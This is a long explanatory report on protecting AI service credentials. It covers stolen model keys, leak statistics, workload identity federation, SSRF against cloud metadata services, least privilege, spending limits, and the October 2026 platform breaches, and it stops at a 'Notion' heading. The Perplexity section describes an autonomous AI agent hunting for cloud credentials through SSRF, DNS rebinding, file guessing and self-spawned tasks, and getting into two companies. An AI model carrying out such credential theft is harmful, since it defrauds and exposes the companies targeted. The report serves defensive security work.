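In Wiz's Case A, bulk misuse of a stolen key lasted 30 hours. At $100,000 a day, the highest daily rate Google reported, that would cost $125,000. If the thief had instead stolen a one-hour token at a random moment before it expired, the token would have had 30 minutes left on average, and the expected cost at the same rate would be $2,083.

The same calculation works for other lifetimes. The table assumes that the thief starts immediately, that spending is constant and that the company always revokes the credential after 30 hours if it hasn't expired.

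| Lifetime of the credential | Average time for misuse | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| No expiry | 30 hours | $125,000 |
| 30 days | 29.4 hours | $122,400 |
| 7 days | 27.3 hours | $113,800 |
| 1 day | 12 hours | $50,000 |
| 12 hours | 6 hours | $25,000 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | $2,083 |

In about 18% of thefts, a seven-day key has less than 30 hours left before it expires, and misuse then lasts 15 hours on average. In the other 82%, the thief gets the full 30 hours. Monthly or even weekly expiry therefore prevents little misuse by a thief who acts at once, and monthly rotation has the same weakness. Monthly expiry is much more useful against old leaks, such as a key found in a web archive a year later.

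All these figures assume that the thief cannot obtain a new token. That is reasonable if the token leaked through a log, but wrong if the thief controls the machine or has the credential that the program exchanges for tokens. In those cases, the thief can get a new token every hour until someone notices, which brings the cost back to $125,000.

The estimate also depends on the theft happening at a random moment. If a program writes each new token to a public log, a thief watching the log gets nearly the full hour, worth up to $4,167. But the thief in Case A waited four days between testing the key and using it heavily, and a one-hour token would have expired by then.

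Short token lifetimes have a drawback, since a program that cannot renew its token stops working. OpenAI advises renewing the token before it expires, allowing for slow connections and inaccurate clocks.

### How many secrets leak

GitGuardian reports that it found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. It tied 1,275,105 of them to AI services, an 81% rise.

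These figures come from *State of Secrets Sprawl*, which is a vendor's measurement and not a census. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) noted of the previous edition that the count depends on which secrets the detectors recognise, what counts as a secret and how the company handles duplicates. Comparing the two editions supports this. The earlier one gave 23,770,171 secrets for 2024, which would make the rise to 28.65 million about 21%, not 34%. GitGuardian presumably recounted 2024 under different rules.

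GitGuardian reports that public commits grew by 43% in 2025, so by either count there were fewer leaked secrets per commit than in 2024. Leaks tied to AI services grew faster than commits, but not all of these are keys to models, because GitGuardian also discusses databases and search services that developers often use in AI projects. Its more specific figures include about 113,000 keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese model developer, and more than 130,000 for Hugging Face.

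Commits written with Anthropic's Claude Code leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2%, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. GitGuardian warns against blaming the tool alone, since people decide what to publish. Also, more than half of the developers active in 2025 made their first public commit that year, and beginners may both leak more secrets and rely more on AI.

The most worrying figure is that more than 64% of the leaked secrets GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked when it retested them in January 2026. A year earlier the share was nearly 70%, so owners revoked fewer than one in ten of the remaining valid secrets during 2025. The test excludes secrets that GitGuardian can't check with the provider, which make up about 46% of the critical ones. It also doesn't show what each secret gives access to. Despite these limits, waiting for owners to notice a leak clearly doesn't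 work.

#### Websites, hosted apps and container images

Academic studies have found fewer leaked keys, but they usually examine other places or count more strictly. Demir and colleagues began with about two million strings that looked like credentials for 14 services, but only 1,748 worked. Most of the rest were false matches, because many harmless codes on web pages look like GitHub's older tokens. The pattern for OpenAI keys is more distinctive, and 181 of 1,037 matches worked. Most of the others were probably real keys that their owners had already revoked.

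The working credentials had been public for 12 months on average. Most were in JavaScript, the code a website sends to the visitor's browser, often in files that a build tool had assembled from many parts. Such a tool can copy a key from a developer's private settings into the public file, so a scan of the source code would not find it. The researchers looked only at front pages and at 14 of the 557 types of credential they detected, so the true number of exposed credentials is certainly higher.

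Gu and colleagues examined 972,546 AI apps on the hosting platforms Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope. They found 3,418 different tokens in the code or container images of 4,846 apps, about one app in 200. Hugging Face already scans for such tokens, but many had got through. The most common type was an RSA private key, which programs use for encryption and logins, rather than a model key.

Keys in container images are easy to overlook because images have layers. If a developer copies a key into one layer and deletes it in the next, the key remains in the earlier layer. Developers also build new images on top of existing ones, so a leaked key can spread. Replicate's staff had left a Hugging Face token in the image of an official app, and Gu and colleagues found the same token in 76 other apps. The problem predates the current wave of AI services. *Secrets Revealed in Container Images*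 (Dahlmanns and Decker, 2023) found secrets in 8.5% of 337,171 public images, mostly private keys.

### Keys inside mobile apps

A key inside a mobile app is no longer secret once the app is released, because anyone can download it and find the key by unpacking the app or watching what it sends. The provider will accept the key from anyone who extracts it and charge the developer for their use.

In *Mind your key*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 444 iPhone apps with AI features. They decrypted each phone's traffic by routing it through their own computer, and searched it for credentials. They then repeated the app's request once with a harmless prompt to see whether the server would accept it. They found a way to use the model without permission in 282 apps (64%) and confirmed full access in 146, about a third of the sample. They tested only apps they could try without paying, and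 paid apps may be better protected.

According to Help Net Security's *Hundreds of AI-powered iOS apps found exposing credentials*, only 54 of these apps exposed a provider's key placed in the app itself, while 136 exposed a token and 92 relied on a server that required no credential. Those 92 apps followed half of the usual advice by keeping the key on a server and calling that server. A thief could not read the key but could still use it by sending prompts to the open server. Some of the token systems were hardly better. Gao and colleagues found servers that accepted expired tokens, and tokens with lifetimes of up to 100 years.

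Three months after the developers were told about the problems, a second test found that only 28% of the 282 apps had been fixed. Revoking a key is quick, but a developer whose server accepts requests from anyone has to build a login system, and there is no key to revoke in the meantime.

Android apps have similar problems. In *LM-Scout*, Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues (2025) bypassed at least one restriction on model use in 127 of 181 apps. Their definition of a problem is broader, though, because it includes persuading a travel assistant to discuss other subjects.

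Anthropic now offers an alternative for iPhone and Mac apps. Apple's App Attest service confirms that an installation is a genuine copy of the developer's app, and Anthropic then gives it a token that lasts an hour and can only be used to send messages to a model. Stealing the app's code is therefore no longer enough to gain access to the model. But a user who watches the traffic on their own phone could presumably still read the token, so the developer should also limit how much each user can spend.

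### Google keys that became secrets

For more than a decade, Google told developers that certain API keys were not secret. Its instructions required any website that showed a Google map to include the key in its page, where every visitor could see it. Google used the key to identify which project to bill, and website owners could restrict where it worked.

Those keys could also give access to Gemini if someone enabled the Gemini API in the same Google Cloud project. In a February 2026 report for Truffle Security, *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, Leon describes how this happened. A developer publishes a key for a map. Years later, a colleague enables Gemini for an internal experiment, and the old key now works for Gemini without warning. A stranger could use it to run models at the company's expense and, in some cases, read files the company had uploaded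 to Gemini.

Leon searched a public archive of web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 working keys with this problem. One was on a Google product's website and had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. Google first told Truffle Security that the behaviour was intended, but reclassified the report as a bug a week later, after seeing examples from its own sites.

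CloudSEK then checked the 10,000 most installed Android apps and found 32 such keys in 22 of them. One key, from an English-learning app, gave access to a list of audio files that were probably recordings of users' speech. The other 31 exposed no stored files, but someone could still use them to run up charges. SecurityWeek reports that another company, Quokka, found over 35,000 Google keys in 250,000 Android apps. CloudSEK's count is lower partly because the company examined far fewer apps and counted only keys that opened Gemini.

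Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) confirms the problem and cites one developer who reported $82,000 in charges within 48 hours and another who claimed an attacker had cost them $1 million. Google began rejecting unrestricted standard keys for Gemini on 19 June 2026 and announced that it would reject all standard keys by September.

The map keys became dangerous when Google started accepting them for Gemini, although the keys had not changed and nobody had leaked them. Whether a key needs to be secret therefore depends on what it currently gives access to, which can change when a colleague enables a new service. A company should check its existing keys when that happens, including those it published on purpose. Google's new auth keys prevent a map key from later gaining access to Gemini, but a developer who puts an auth key in a mobile app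 exposes a working Gemini key from the start.

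## Replacing stored keys with workload identity

A workload identity is an identity that a platform gives to a running program so that the program does not have to store a key. The support assistant's cloud identity is an example.

A secrets manager protects a stored key, but the application still receives a copy that can leak. A program with a workload identity requests a credential when it needs one, so there is no key to copy in advance, and the credential soon expires. Many companies need both methods, as does the assistant.

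Workload identity is simple within one cloud, since the same provider runs the program, the document bucket and the managed model. An outside company can't see which programs that provider has started. With workload identity federation, the outside company accepts signed statements about the caller's identity from the caller's platform.

### A federated exchange

Suppose the company moves the assistant from the managed model to Anthropic's own API. The assistant runs on Kubernetes, software that starts and supervises containers. To set up Anthropic's exchange, an administrator first registers the company's Kubernetes cluster with Anthropic as an issuer, a system whose signed statements Anthropic will accept. She then creates a service account at Anthropic and writes a rule specifying which statements from the cluster entitle a program to act as that account.

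1. The cluster signs a short statement about the running program, in the form of a JWT, and puts it in a file inside the container.
2. The program sends the statement to Anthropic, along with the ID of the rule it wants to use.
3. Anthropic checks the signature with the cluster's public key, then checks the statement's contents against the rule.
4. Anthropic returns a short-lived token for the service account.
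5. The program sends this token with each request to the model and repeats the exchange before the token expires.

The public key can check signatures but cannot create them, so a thief who copied everything Anthropic stores about the arrangement still couldn't sign a new statement.

The statement contains a few standard fields, and OpenAI, which runs a similar exchange, rejects any statement that lacks one of them.

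| Field | Meaning | Value for the assistant | Purpose of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer (iss) | Who signed the statement | The company's production cluster | To reject platforms the company never registered |
| Subject (sub) | Which program it describes | The account "assistant" in the group "support" | To tell the assistant from other programs in the cluster |
| Audience (aud) | Who should accept it | Anthropic | To reject statements meant for another service |
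| Issue and expiry times (iat, exp) | When it is valid | 09:00 to 09:10 | To reject old copies |
| Key ID (kid) | Which of the issuer's keys signed it | The cluster's current key | To let the issuer replace its keys without an outage |

The audience field is easy to overlook, but without it, any service that received a statement from the assistant could forward it to Anthropic and pose as the assistant.

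Platforms format the subject differently, which is awkward for a company that uses several clouds. SPIFFE, an open standard, gives every program a name in one format, made up of a trust domain (usually the organisation) and a path such as "support/assistant". The program receives its name in a signed document, either a JWT or a certificate. Defakto, which sells SPIFFE identities, shows in its *Tutorial* how to map such a name to a service account at Anthropic. OpenAI's exchange accepts the JWT but not the certificate.

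Someone also has to enter the right subject in the rule, and a typing mistake could admit the wrong program. Mistral AI, a French model developer, avoids this by copying the subject from a statement that the administrator supplies. The statement must contain a random, single-use audience that Mistral AI generates, and only someone who can run the program can obtain such a statement.

### Which model developers accept it

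Anthropic accepts federated identity on all Claude API endpoints. OpenAI accepts it for its main API and is testing it for Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's administrative API, probably the most sensitive part of the account, still requires a fixed, stored admin key.

Mistral AI's *Service accounts* recommends federation for programs that run in Kubernetes or use another standard issuer, and a long-lived key for workers outside Kubernetes. The instructions are for workers that run multi-step jobs, so a company that only wants to call a model should first confirm that federation covers model calls.

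Google's developer API for Gemini still relies mainly on keys. Google's *Authentication with OAuth quickstart* presents OAuth, a standard for granting limited access through tokens, as an option for customers who need stricter control. Google's managed platform avoids this reliance on keys because it uses identity and access management (IAM). A program in another cloud can authenticate to Google Cloud through identity federation, and Google Cloud advises creating a service account key only if the program's identity provider doesn't support federation.

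Other software can limit the choice too. n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, lists an API key as the only way to connect it to Mistral's models.

Old keys can also undermine a switch to federation. If Anthropic's software library finds an API key in the program's settings, it uses the key and ignores federation without warning. The assistant would still work, so the company might believe for months that it had stopped using keys. Anthropic therefore advises customers to set up federation alongside the old key, remove the key from every place that supplies it, check which credential the program now uses, and only then revoke the key.

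### Converting the support assistant

With the assistant back on its managed model, the company can go through its programs' calls one at a time.

| Call | Credential now | Credential after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Application to managed model, document bucket and secret store | Cloud identity | No change |
| Build system to application | Stored deployment credential | The build system's own cloud identity |
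| Inference platform to weights bucket | Cloud access key | The platform's own identity, if the company's cloud can recognise it |
| Application to inference platform | API key | The same key, unless the platform starts accepting federation |
| Application to ticket system | Fixed token | The same token, until the team that runs the system changes it |

In the third row, the company's cloud checks the statement, and the platform has to prove its identity. Fireworks AI's arrangement for Microsoft's storage works this way.

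The two remaining secrets are the session-signing key and the private key of the website's certificate. Federation can't replace them because the application doesn't use them to log in to another service. The application could still avoid holding the session-signing key by having the cloud's key management service sign each cookie.

Conversion to workload identity removes two of the six stored secrets that the assistant's programs started with. A thief could have used one to replace the application's code and the other to copy the fine-tuned weights.

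Other companies will probably end up with a similar mixture. HashiCorp's *The future of secrets and identity management* argues that most organisations depend on older systems, outside services and databases that can't issue temporary credentials, so they will have to keep managing some fixed secrets for the foreseeable future. HashiCorp sells a secrets manager, so it benefits from this conclusion, but the assistant's last two rows support it.

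### The metadata service and server-side request forgery

A program on a rented machine usually gets its cloud credentials from the instance metadata service. On Amazon's machines this service has a fixed internal address, and AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that only software on the machine can reach it. For its first ten years the service answered any plain request, so a program needed no proof of identity beyond running on the machine.

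Server-side request forgery (SSRF) means tricking an application into making a request on the attacker's behalf. Suppose customers could paste a link to a screenshot into the support assistant, and the application fetched the picture. An attacker could paste the metadata service's address instead. The service would answer because the request came from the application's machine, and the application might then show the attacker its cloud credentials, which the attacker could use to run the managed model at the company's expense.

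The risk extends to federated access. Anthropic's *Use WIF with Google Cloud* notes that Google's metadata server also issues the signed statements that programs exchange for Claude tokens. An attacker who successfully forges a request to that server could therefore gain access to a model outside Google's cloud. AI services are particularly exposed to this attack because many of them read web pages and files for their users.

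One defence is for the application to look up the domain name in each link, check the IP address it gets, and connect to exactly that address, doing the same for every redirect. Comparing the link with a list of forbidden addresses is not enough, because the same address can be written in several ways and a harmless website can redirect the application to an internal one. The application must connect to the address it checked because a domain name can point to a public address during the check and an internal one a moment later, a trick called DNS rebinding. Fetching links from a separate machine that has no cloud identity is safer still.

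The other main defence is session-based metadata access, which AWS introduced in 2019 as version 2 of its service. A program must first send a PUT request, rather than the GET request used to fetch a page, to obtain a session token, and then include the token in every later request. Colm MacCarthaigh, an AWS engineer quoted by the security company Duo, compares the token to a password that the software gets for itself. An attacker who can only choose which link the application fetches usually can't change the request type or add a token.

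AWS's *How Instance Metadata Service Version 2 works* describes two further protections. The service refuses session requests that carry a header typical of forwarded traffic, which blocks many requests sent through badly configured proxies. It also limits how many network hops its reply can travel. According to AWS's *IMDSv2*, this limit is two hops for machines that run Amazon Linux 2023, so that programs in containers can still use the service.

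Session-based access doesn't help if the attacker can run commands on the machine or control the whole request, because they can then obtain a session token like any other program. The security company Tenable similarly warns that another flaw can leave a machine with version 2 open to attack. Some machines may still accept the old kind of request. InfoQ (2023) reported that AWS planned to change the default only from mid-2024, so a company should check its older machines.

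### The attack on Perplexity

In late October 2026, an AI agent began looking for weaknesses of this kind at Perplexity, an AI search company, in an attempt at LLMjacking. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that the agent was searching for AWS credentials or service tokens that could run two of the newest frontier models through Bedrock.

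Le Monde Informatique's *Un agent autonome a tenté de pirater Perplexity pour dérober des identifiants* (2026) dates the activity from 24 October to 8 November. The attacker first created a few disposable accounts and probed slowly. On 2 November the agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, averaging about 62 a second and peaking at over 200. *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (Markovic, 2026) describes two more bursts the next day, of about 9,300 and 12,700 requests. The attacker used more than 40 accounts and about 290 intermediate addresses, so a per-account limit could slow the probing but not stop it.

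The agent tried several routes, and different checks blocked them.

| What the agent tried | What happened |
|---|---|
| Making Perplexity's link-fetching features request the metadata service | The check on outgoing addresses blocked every attempt |
| Guessing the names of secret files in Amazon storage, 3,681 times in 14 hours | It opened no private file |
| Gaining more permissions and reaching other customers' data | Authorisation checks refused |

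Aravind Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, said the agent had tried disguised addresses, redirects and DNS rebinding. He credited a check that looks up the address at connection time. The case is good evidence for that check, but it doesn't test session-based metadata access, because no forged request reached the metadata service.

Perplexity also found more than 10,000 files on a server that the attacker had left open to the public. The files showed that the agent ran on Cairn, an open-source framework for security testing. In one campaign, a single agent created 276 further tasks for itself in 19.5 hours. It marked 37 lines of attack as dead ends, but later tasks returned to 19 of them. Such an attacker can try again with little effort, so a defence that works only most of the time is risky.

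The files also described attacks on two other companies. At one, according to Markovic, the agent found a customer's token that someone had deleted from the code but that remained in the code's history. The token still worked and gave the agent administrator control of that customer's workspace. The Hacker News reports that the agent obtained cloud credentials at both companies.

All of this comes from Perplexity, which has an interest in reporting that its defences held and credits one of its own products with noticing the attack. ThreatRoundup's *One Prompt, 276 Tasks* (2026) reports Perplexity's caution that the findings about the other two companies rest on the agent's logs, which may overstate what the agent achieved.

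### The case for removing every stored key

Anthropic's announcement of federation argues that a program without static credentials has none to create, rotate or leak. The fuller argument is that thieves mostly find keys where people store or copy them, federation leaves no keys there, a stolen token soon becomes useless, and only the right program can get another.

The Perplexity case supports the first premise, though it is only one case. Two weeks of attempts to extract credentials from a running service failed, while an old token in another company's code history apparently worked. GitGuardian's finding that most secrets leaked in 2022 still worked in 2026 also supports the premise.

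The second premise holds only if the platform provides the program's first identity. In WSO2's *Authenticate Agents with their own Agent ID to Claude API*, an AI agent logs in to an identity server with an ID and a secret, then exchanges the statement it receives for a Claude token. The login secret brings back the problem of secret zero, although the company at least controls the identity server.

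#### Theft of a valid token

How long a stolen token remains usable depends on the issuer. OpenAI's tokens last up to an hour and expire no later than the statement that the program presented. Anthropic's last an hour by default, and a customer can choose a lifetime of up to a day, but no token can last more than twice the time left on the statement. If the statement has ten minutes left, OpenAI's token can last ten minutes and Anthropic's twenty.

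A receiving service can also tie each token to a private key that the program holds, so that a copied token is useless without the key. Google Cloud does this for AI agents that run on its platform. OpenAI and Anthropic still issue bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them.

#### Rules that admit the wrong program

The rule determines which programs are admitted, and a careless rule can admit the wrong ones. GitHub, where developers store code and run build jobs, uses one issuer for all its customers. Checking the issuer therefore proves only that a job runs on GitHub, which is also true of millions of strangers' jobs.

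The subject has to identify the job. According to Anthropic's *Use WIF with GitHub Actions*, it contains the name of the repository (the project's code store) and the event that started the job. That event might be a change to the main version of the code or a pull request, a proposed change that may not have been reviewed yet. If a rule accepts every subject that starts with the repository's name, an employee's unreviewed code can obtain a token. A rule that accepts anything starting with "northwind" is worse, because a stranger could register an organisation called "northwind-fans" and its subjects would match too.

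OpenAI rejects rules that consist only of a wildcard (a symbol that matches anything) and recommends exact matches. Its example uses a wildcard for the subject but also requires an exact repository and branch, and every condition must hold. Broad rules are tempting because they keep working when a developer renames something. They are also harder to notice than a leaked key, because scanners won't find them in published code.

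#### A compromised program

The last premise fails if an intruder controls the program. The platform certifies the program's name and where it runs, and a break-in changes neither, so the receiving service has no basis for refusing the intruder a new token.

Anyone with permission to start a container under the assistant's name in the cluster can obtain the same tokens, so the intruder may not need to break into the assistant. That permission is now as sensitive as the old API key was. Anthropic similarly warns that federation is only as strong as the identity provider that signs the statements.

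Even so, the company is better off than it was with a fixed key. An intruder must maintain access to the company's systems, where someone may notice, instead of using a copied key from anywhere for months. Anthropic also records each exchange and request under the service account, which helps the company find the program responsible. Federation largely solves the problem of forgotten copies, which is reason enough to adopt it, but the company still has to secure its programs and limit what each identity may do.

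### Releasing keys only to approved code

Attestation addresses part of the weakness by letting a machine prove what software it started with. It relies on confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts a program's memory so that the machine's operator can't read it. When the program starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software and signs a report containing it. A key management service then compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions and releases a decryption key only if the fingerprint is on the list.

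The company could use this for its fine-tuned weights. It would encrypt them before sending them to the inference platform, and its key service would release the key only to a protected machine running an approved version of the model server. Someone who copied the weights file from the platform's storage could not run it. The company would have to approve a new fingerprint each time the platform updated the model server, and the platform would have to offer suitable machines.

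Attestation doesn't show that the approved software is free of flaws. If an attacker takes over the model server through a bug after it starts, the fingerprint is still correct and the key is already in memory. Google Cloud states that its confidential machines don't protect against attacks on the application or against authorised users with access to the machine. It recommends restricting and logging that access separately.

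Researchers have also attacked the hardware. Three attacks published in 2025, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, required physical access to place a small device between a server's processor and its memory. TEE.fail recovered keys that Intel processors use to sign their reports. An attacker with such a key could make an unprotected machine look protected, and the company's key service would then release the key to the weights. StackWarp, published in January 2026, needed no physical access. It let someone who controlled a server's host software interfere with protected programs on AMD processors, and AMD has released a fix.

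Intel and AMD treat physical attacks as out of scope for these products. That is reasonable if the machine is in a large cloud provider's guarded data centre and the main worry is an intruder on the network. It is a bigger problem if the company wants protection from the inference platform itself, because whoever runs the platform's machines may be able to open them.

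## Limiting what a stolen credential can reach

A program with a workload identity stores no key, but an intruder who takes over the program can do whatever that identity is allowed to do. Least privilege limits what the intruder gains by giving each identity only the permissions its task needs. The support assistant needs its cloud identity only to run one managed model, read company documents and fetch its own secrets.

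### Two versions of the assistant's permissions

A developer in a hurry might give the application full access to the model service, the storage service and the secret store, in every region and from any network address. The assistant would work at once and keep working whenever somebody added a feature.

A narrow version takes longer to write:

- The application may run one named model in one region, and may do nothing else in the model service.
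- It may read the billing and help folders of the document bucket.
- It may read the three secrets it uses.
- It may do all this only from the company's private network in the cloud.

IAM evaluates each request separately and keeps no running total, so these rules can't enforce a budget. The company therefore also sets limits of 30 model calls a minute and $500 a day, and the application allows each customer 40 questions a day.

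| What a thief tries | Broad version | Narrow version |
|---|---|---|
| Using a copied credential from another computer | Works | Fails |
| Running a more expensive model | Works | Fails |
| Changing how long the provider keeps everyone's prompts | Works | Fails |
| Copying the fine-tuned weights | Works | Fails |
| Running the assistant's own model | Works in every region, up to the account's full quota | Works only from inside the company's network, up to the limits |
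| Reading the session-signing key | Works | Works only from inside the company's network |

The last row shows that least privilege can't protect what the application itself needs. An intruder inside the application can still read the signing key unless the company moves signing to a key management service.

The network rule gives the most protection against a copied credential. In Wiz's Case A, the stolen key's normal traffic came from the breached platform's servers, while Read and McCarthy traced the bulk misuse to a home internet address and then to a hosting company. A rule that accepted only the platform's addresses would have blocked all 800,000 calls. The rule works only if the platform has stable addresses that it shares with no one else, and it doesn't stop an intruder on the platform's own machines.

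Limiting the key to certain models might have helped less. The thief tested the key with Claude Fable 5.1, which failed, and then with Opus 5.5, which worked. A key that could run only a small, cheap model would have been worth little to a reseller. But if the victim's own application needed Opus 5.5, the key would still have given the thief access to a model they wanted.

Limiting access by customer is hardest, because IAM identifies the application and not the person using it. The application can request a temporary credential that opens only one customer's folder, and use it while answering that customer. A bug in the document search then can't retrieve another customer's notes. Someone who controls the whole application could still request a credential for each customer in turn.

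### Spending limits and quotas

For an AI service, spending limits and quotas (the provider's ceilings on usage per minute) are security controls. A thief with a model key takes usage that the company pays for, and these are the only settings that limit how much the thief can use. Companies usually treat spending limits as a finance matter and quotas as a nuisance.

The assistant never makes more than 500 calls an hour, or about 8 a minute. The thief in Case A averaged 444 a minute. Under the assistant's limit of 30 a minute, the thief could have made at most 54,000 calls in the same 30 hours, instead of 800,000. Capacity the company never uses mainly helps a thief, so it makes sense to ask the provider for a lower quota, or at least not to ask for a higher one in advance.

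A limit on calls is not enough by itself, because calls vary widely in price. If each call carried a long prompt costing 41 cents, a thief making 30 calls a minute would reach the daily limit of $500 in about 41 minutes. That limit would stop the thief only if the system enforcing it counts tokens as they are used. A limit that relied on cost figures 30 hours old, like those in one of CloudSEK's cases, would not have taken effect during Case A's bulk use.

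Providers usually set quotas separately for each region, so routing calls across regions can weaken them. The key in Case A allowed cross-region routing, and the thief used it for every call. A company that wants its regional quota to work as a limit has to forbid this routing in the key's permissions. It then can't use spare capacity elsewhere when its own region is busy. That matters little for the support assistant, but a service with sudden peaks might reasonably keep cross-region routing.

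### One server with all the keys

An AI gateway holds a company's keys to several model providers, and each application gets a key that works only at the gateway. The gateway can check which models the application may use, count its tokens immediately and refuse requests over its budget. Someone who steals an application's key can therefore use only the models and budget allowed to that application, but an attacker who takes over the gateway gets every provider key.

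Suppose a company has ten applications, each with its own provider key. Each key has a 4% chance of being stolen in a year, and each theft costs $50,000, so the expected yearly loss is $20,000. With a gateway, the theft of one application's key costs $1,000, and the expected yearly loss from such thefts falls to $400. But a breach of the gateway exposes all ten budgets and costs $500,000. The gateway therefore reduces the total expected loss only if its own yearly chance of a breach is below 3.9%, which is roughly the chance of theft for any single application's key.

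If the providers could cap each key at $1,000, expected losses from the ten separate keys would be only $400 a year, and the gateway would add risk without reducing those losses. A gateway is most useful when a company uses several providers whose own limits are slow or missing. Even then, the company should set any available provider limits on the keys inside the gateway.

In March 2026, attackers compromised the supply chain of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, by tampering with the software before users installed it. This kind of attack bypasses much of a gateway's protection because the malicious code runs with the gateway's own access, so the budgets the gateway enforces on applications don't restrict it. Limits set at the model providers still apply, and rules that accept the provider keys only from the gateway's address still block a thief who tries to use the keys elsewhere. A company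 can also install only versions it has already tested and block the gateway from connecting to anything except the model providers.

Attackers may also get in by exploiting flaws in "model routing middleware", which includes gateways. In *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, Greig (2026) quotes a forecast by Google's researchers that criminals will do this.

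A supplier that stores its customers' model keys creates the same concentration. *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Braintrust, which sells software for monitoring AI applications, discovered on 4 May 2026 that attackers had entered one of its AWS accounts. The company warned every customer administrator who had stored a provider key there. SecurityWeek reports that at least one customer was affected and three others saw suspicious jumps in their AI usage. Customers who had given Braintrust a separate key with a low limit would have risked little, and could have revoked it without stopping their own applications.

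### The platform breaches of October 2026

In a threat model, a supplier like Braintrust is an external entity, and the customer can't inspect or repair its systems. The customer can still list which credentials and data the supplier holds and what each credential gives access to. Many companies had to do this in a hurry in October 2026.

Read and McCarthy list nine AI developer platforms, on which developers build or run AI applications, that disclosed incidents that month.

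| Platform | Date in October | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | 6 | Stolen internal credentials |
| Andromeda | 9 | None listed |
| Zeabur | 14 | Stolen credentials |
| Lightning AI | 15 | Stolen credentials |
| OpenCode | 16–17 | A "legacy system" |
| Railway | 20 | Extra permissions gained in its build system (a preliminary finding) |
| Warp | 23 | An outside supplier (suggested, not confirmed) |
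| CommandCode | 28 | None listed |
| Northflank | 30 | None listed |

By 3 November they had added Trigger.dev, Chainstack and Nvidia's Brev. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) adds WorkOS, which brings the total to 13.

The attackers' aim is clearer than their identity. Read and McCarthy found that all the public reports described a search for stored environment variables, especially ones that gave access to AI models. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp each reported signs of a swarm of AI agents, and Andromeda called its incident part of an "industry-wide attack". But no single flaw or shared supplier links the cases. One group may have carried out all of them, or several groups may have separately sought access to AI models, which now has a ready market.

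Some of the harm was unrelated to AI. Social media posts alleged that thieves used keys stored at Railway to take about $371,000 in cryptocurrency. Zeabur announced that it would shut down because of its breach.

A platform must be able to decrypt environment variables to supply them to its customers' programs, so encryption doesn't stop an intruder who can act as the platform. The platform can limit which of its own accounts may read the variables, but the stated causes range from stolen credentials to an old system, so no single repair would have prevented every breach. The limits a customer sets on its own keys work whatever the cause. For example, a key that has a small budget and works only from the platform's addresses is of little use to a thief.

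### Fireworks AI and its customers

Fireworks, the inference platform that lets customers bring their own weights, had two security incidents. On 6 October it found that someone was using its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) explains that the intruder reached environment variables for evaluation jobs, which test a model's answers, including customers' API keys. On 23 October a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research machines had a breach. The next day, an intruder used that provider to reach Fireworks's development machines and run a program there, which exposed more customer data.

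Fireworks's first bulletin did not indicate that the intruder had reached models or datasets. In its 9 November update, Fireworks reported that the intruder had reached customers' billing information and, for a limited number of accounts, secrets, datasets and unfinished model weights. It said it had found no effect on its inference service.

David notes that no one has yet disclosed how the intruder first obtained the internal credentials. Fireworks blames a group that resells stolen model access, but Bot Mutiny says in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) that it could not check the company's claim.

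Fireworks's repairs suggest which restrictions had been missing. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a Chinese news report on the update, says that Fireworks removed surplus permissions, tightened network paths between systems and temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading their own datasets. Stricter separation between development machines and customer data might have contained the second incident, though Fireworks has not published enough detail to be sure.

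#### Uber

Uber had built a cloud storage environment where a supplier could work with images of driver's licences. On 9 October, the supplier told Uber that attackers had used stolen credentials to get into it. CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver's License Records* (2026) reports that the attackers read the images and took names, home addresses, birth dates and licence numbers. Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026) says that Uber, in its notice, blamed credentials at "a service provider". According to Bot Mutiny, the news site TechCrunch identified that provider as Fireworks.

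Uber says the stolen credentials gave no access to its other systems, so separating the supplier's access worked. Within that separate environment, though, the thief could read data on 149,346 people. Uber could have reduced that number by deleting each image once the supplier had processed it, if the work allowed this.

Uber also says its alerts did not go off because the credentials were valid. That explains why an alert for failed logins would not go off, but not why no alert was triggered by a new address or an unusual amount of reading. According to Oversight Institute's *Uber Breach Reveals Third-Party Cloud Security Risks*, Uber's own cloud security team managed the environment.

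David's timeline dates the theft to 7 October, one day after Fireworks found the misuse and two days before the supplier told Uber. If the supplier was Fireworks, a warning on the day it found the misuse might have prevented the theft.

#### Cursor

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had given Fireworks an access key to a storage bucket. The bucket held records of coding sessions, which Cursor's terms allowed it to use for training models. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* says that Fireworks exposed the key and an attacker used it to copy data from the bucket.

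The key was read-only, so the attacker couldn't alter anything in the bucket. But a few of the records contained working credentials. The attacker used these to enter some of Cursor's business software, and from there reached archived source code, customer support emails and more credentials. One of the stolen credentials let the attacker place a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's extension marketplace on 29 October. It stayed there for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users may have received it.

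Read-only access stops a thief from changing files, but not from using the secrets in them. Fewer than 0.01% of Cursor's customers had API credentials in the exposed records, yet the attacker used those records to reach a marketplace that delivers code to users' computers. Scanning the records for secrets before sharing them would probably have prevented this. Most of the records were from 2025, so deleting old ones would have helped too.

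Cursor has since expanded its secret scanning and tightened network rules so that, "where possible", a stolen credential won't work outside its intended location. This isn't always possible because some suppliers can't offer their customers fixed addresses.

#### Notion

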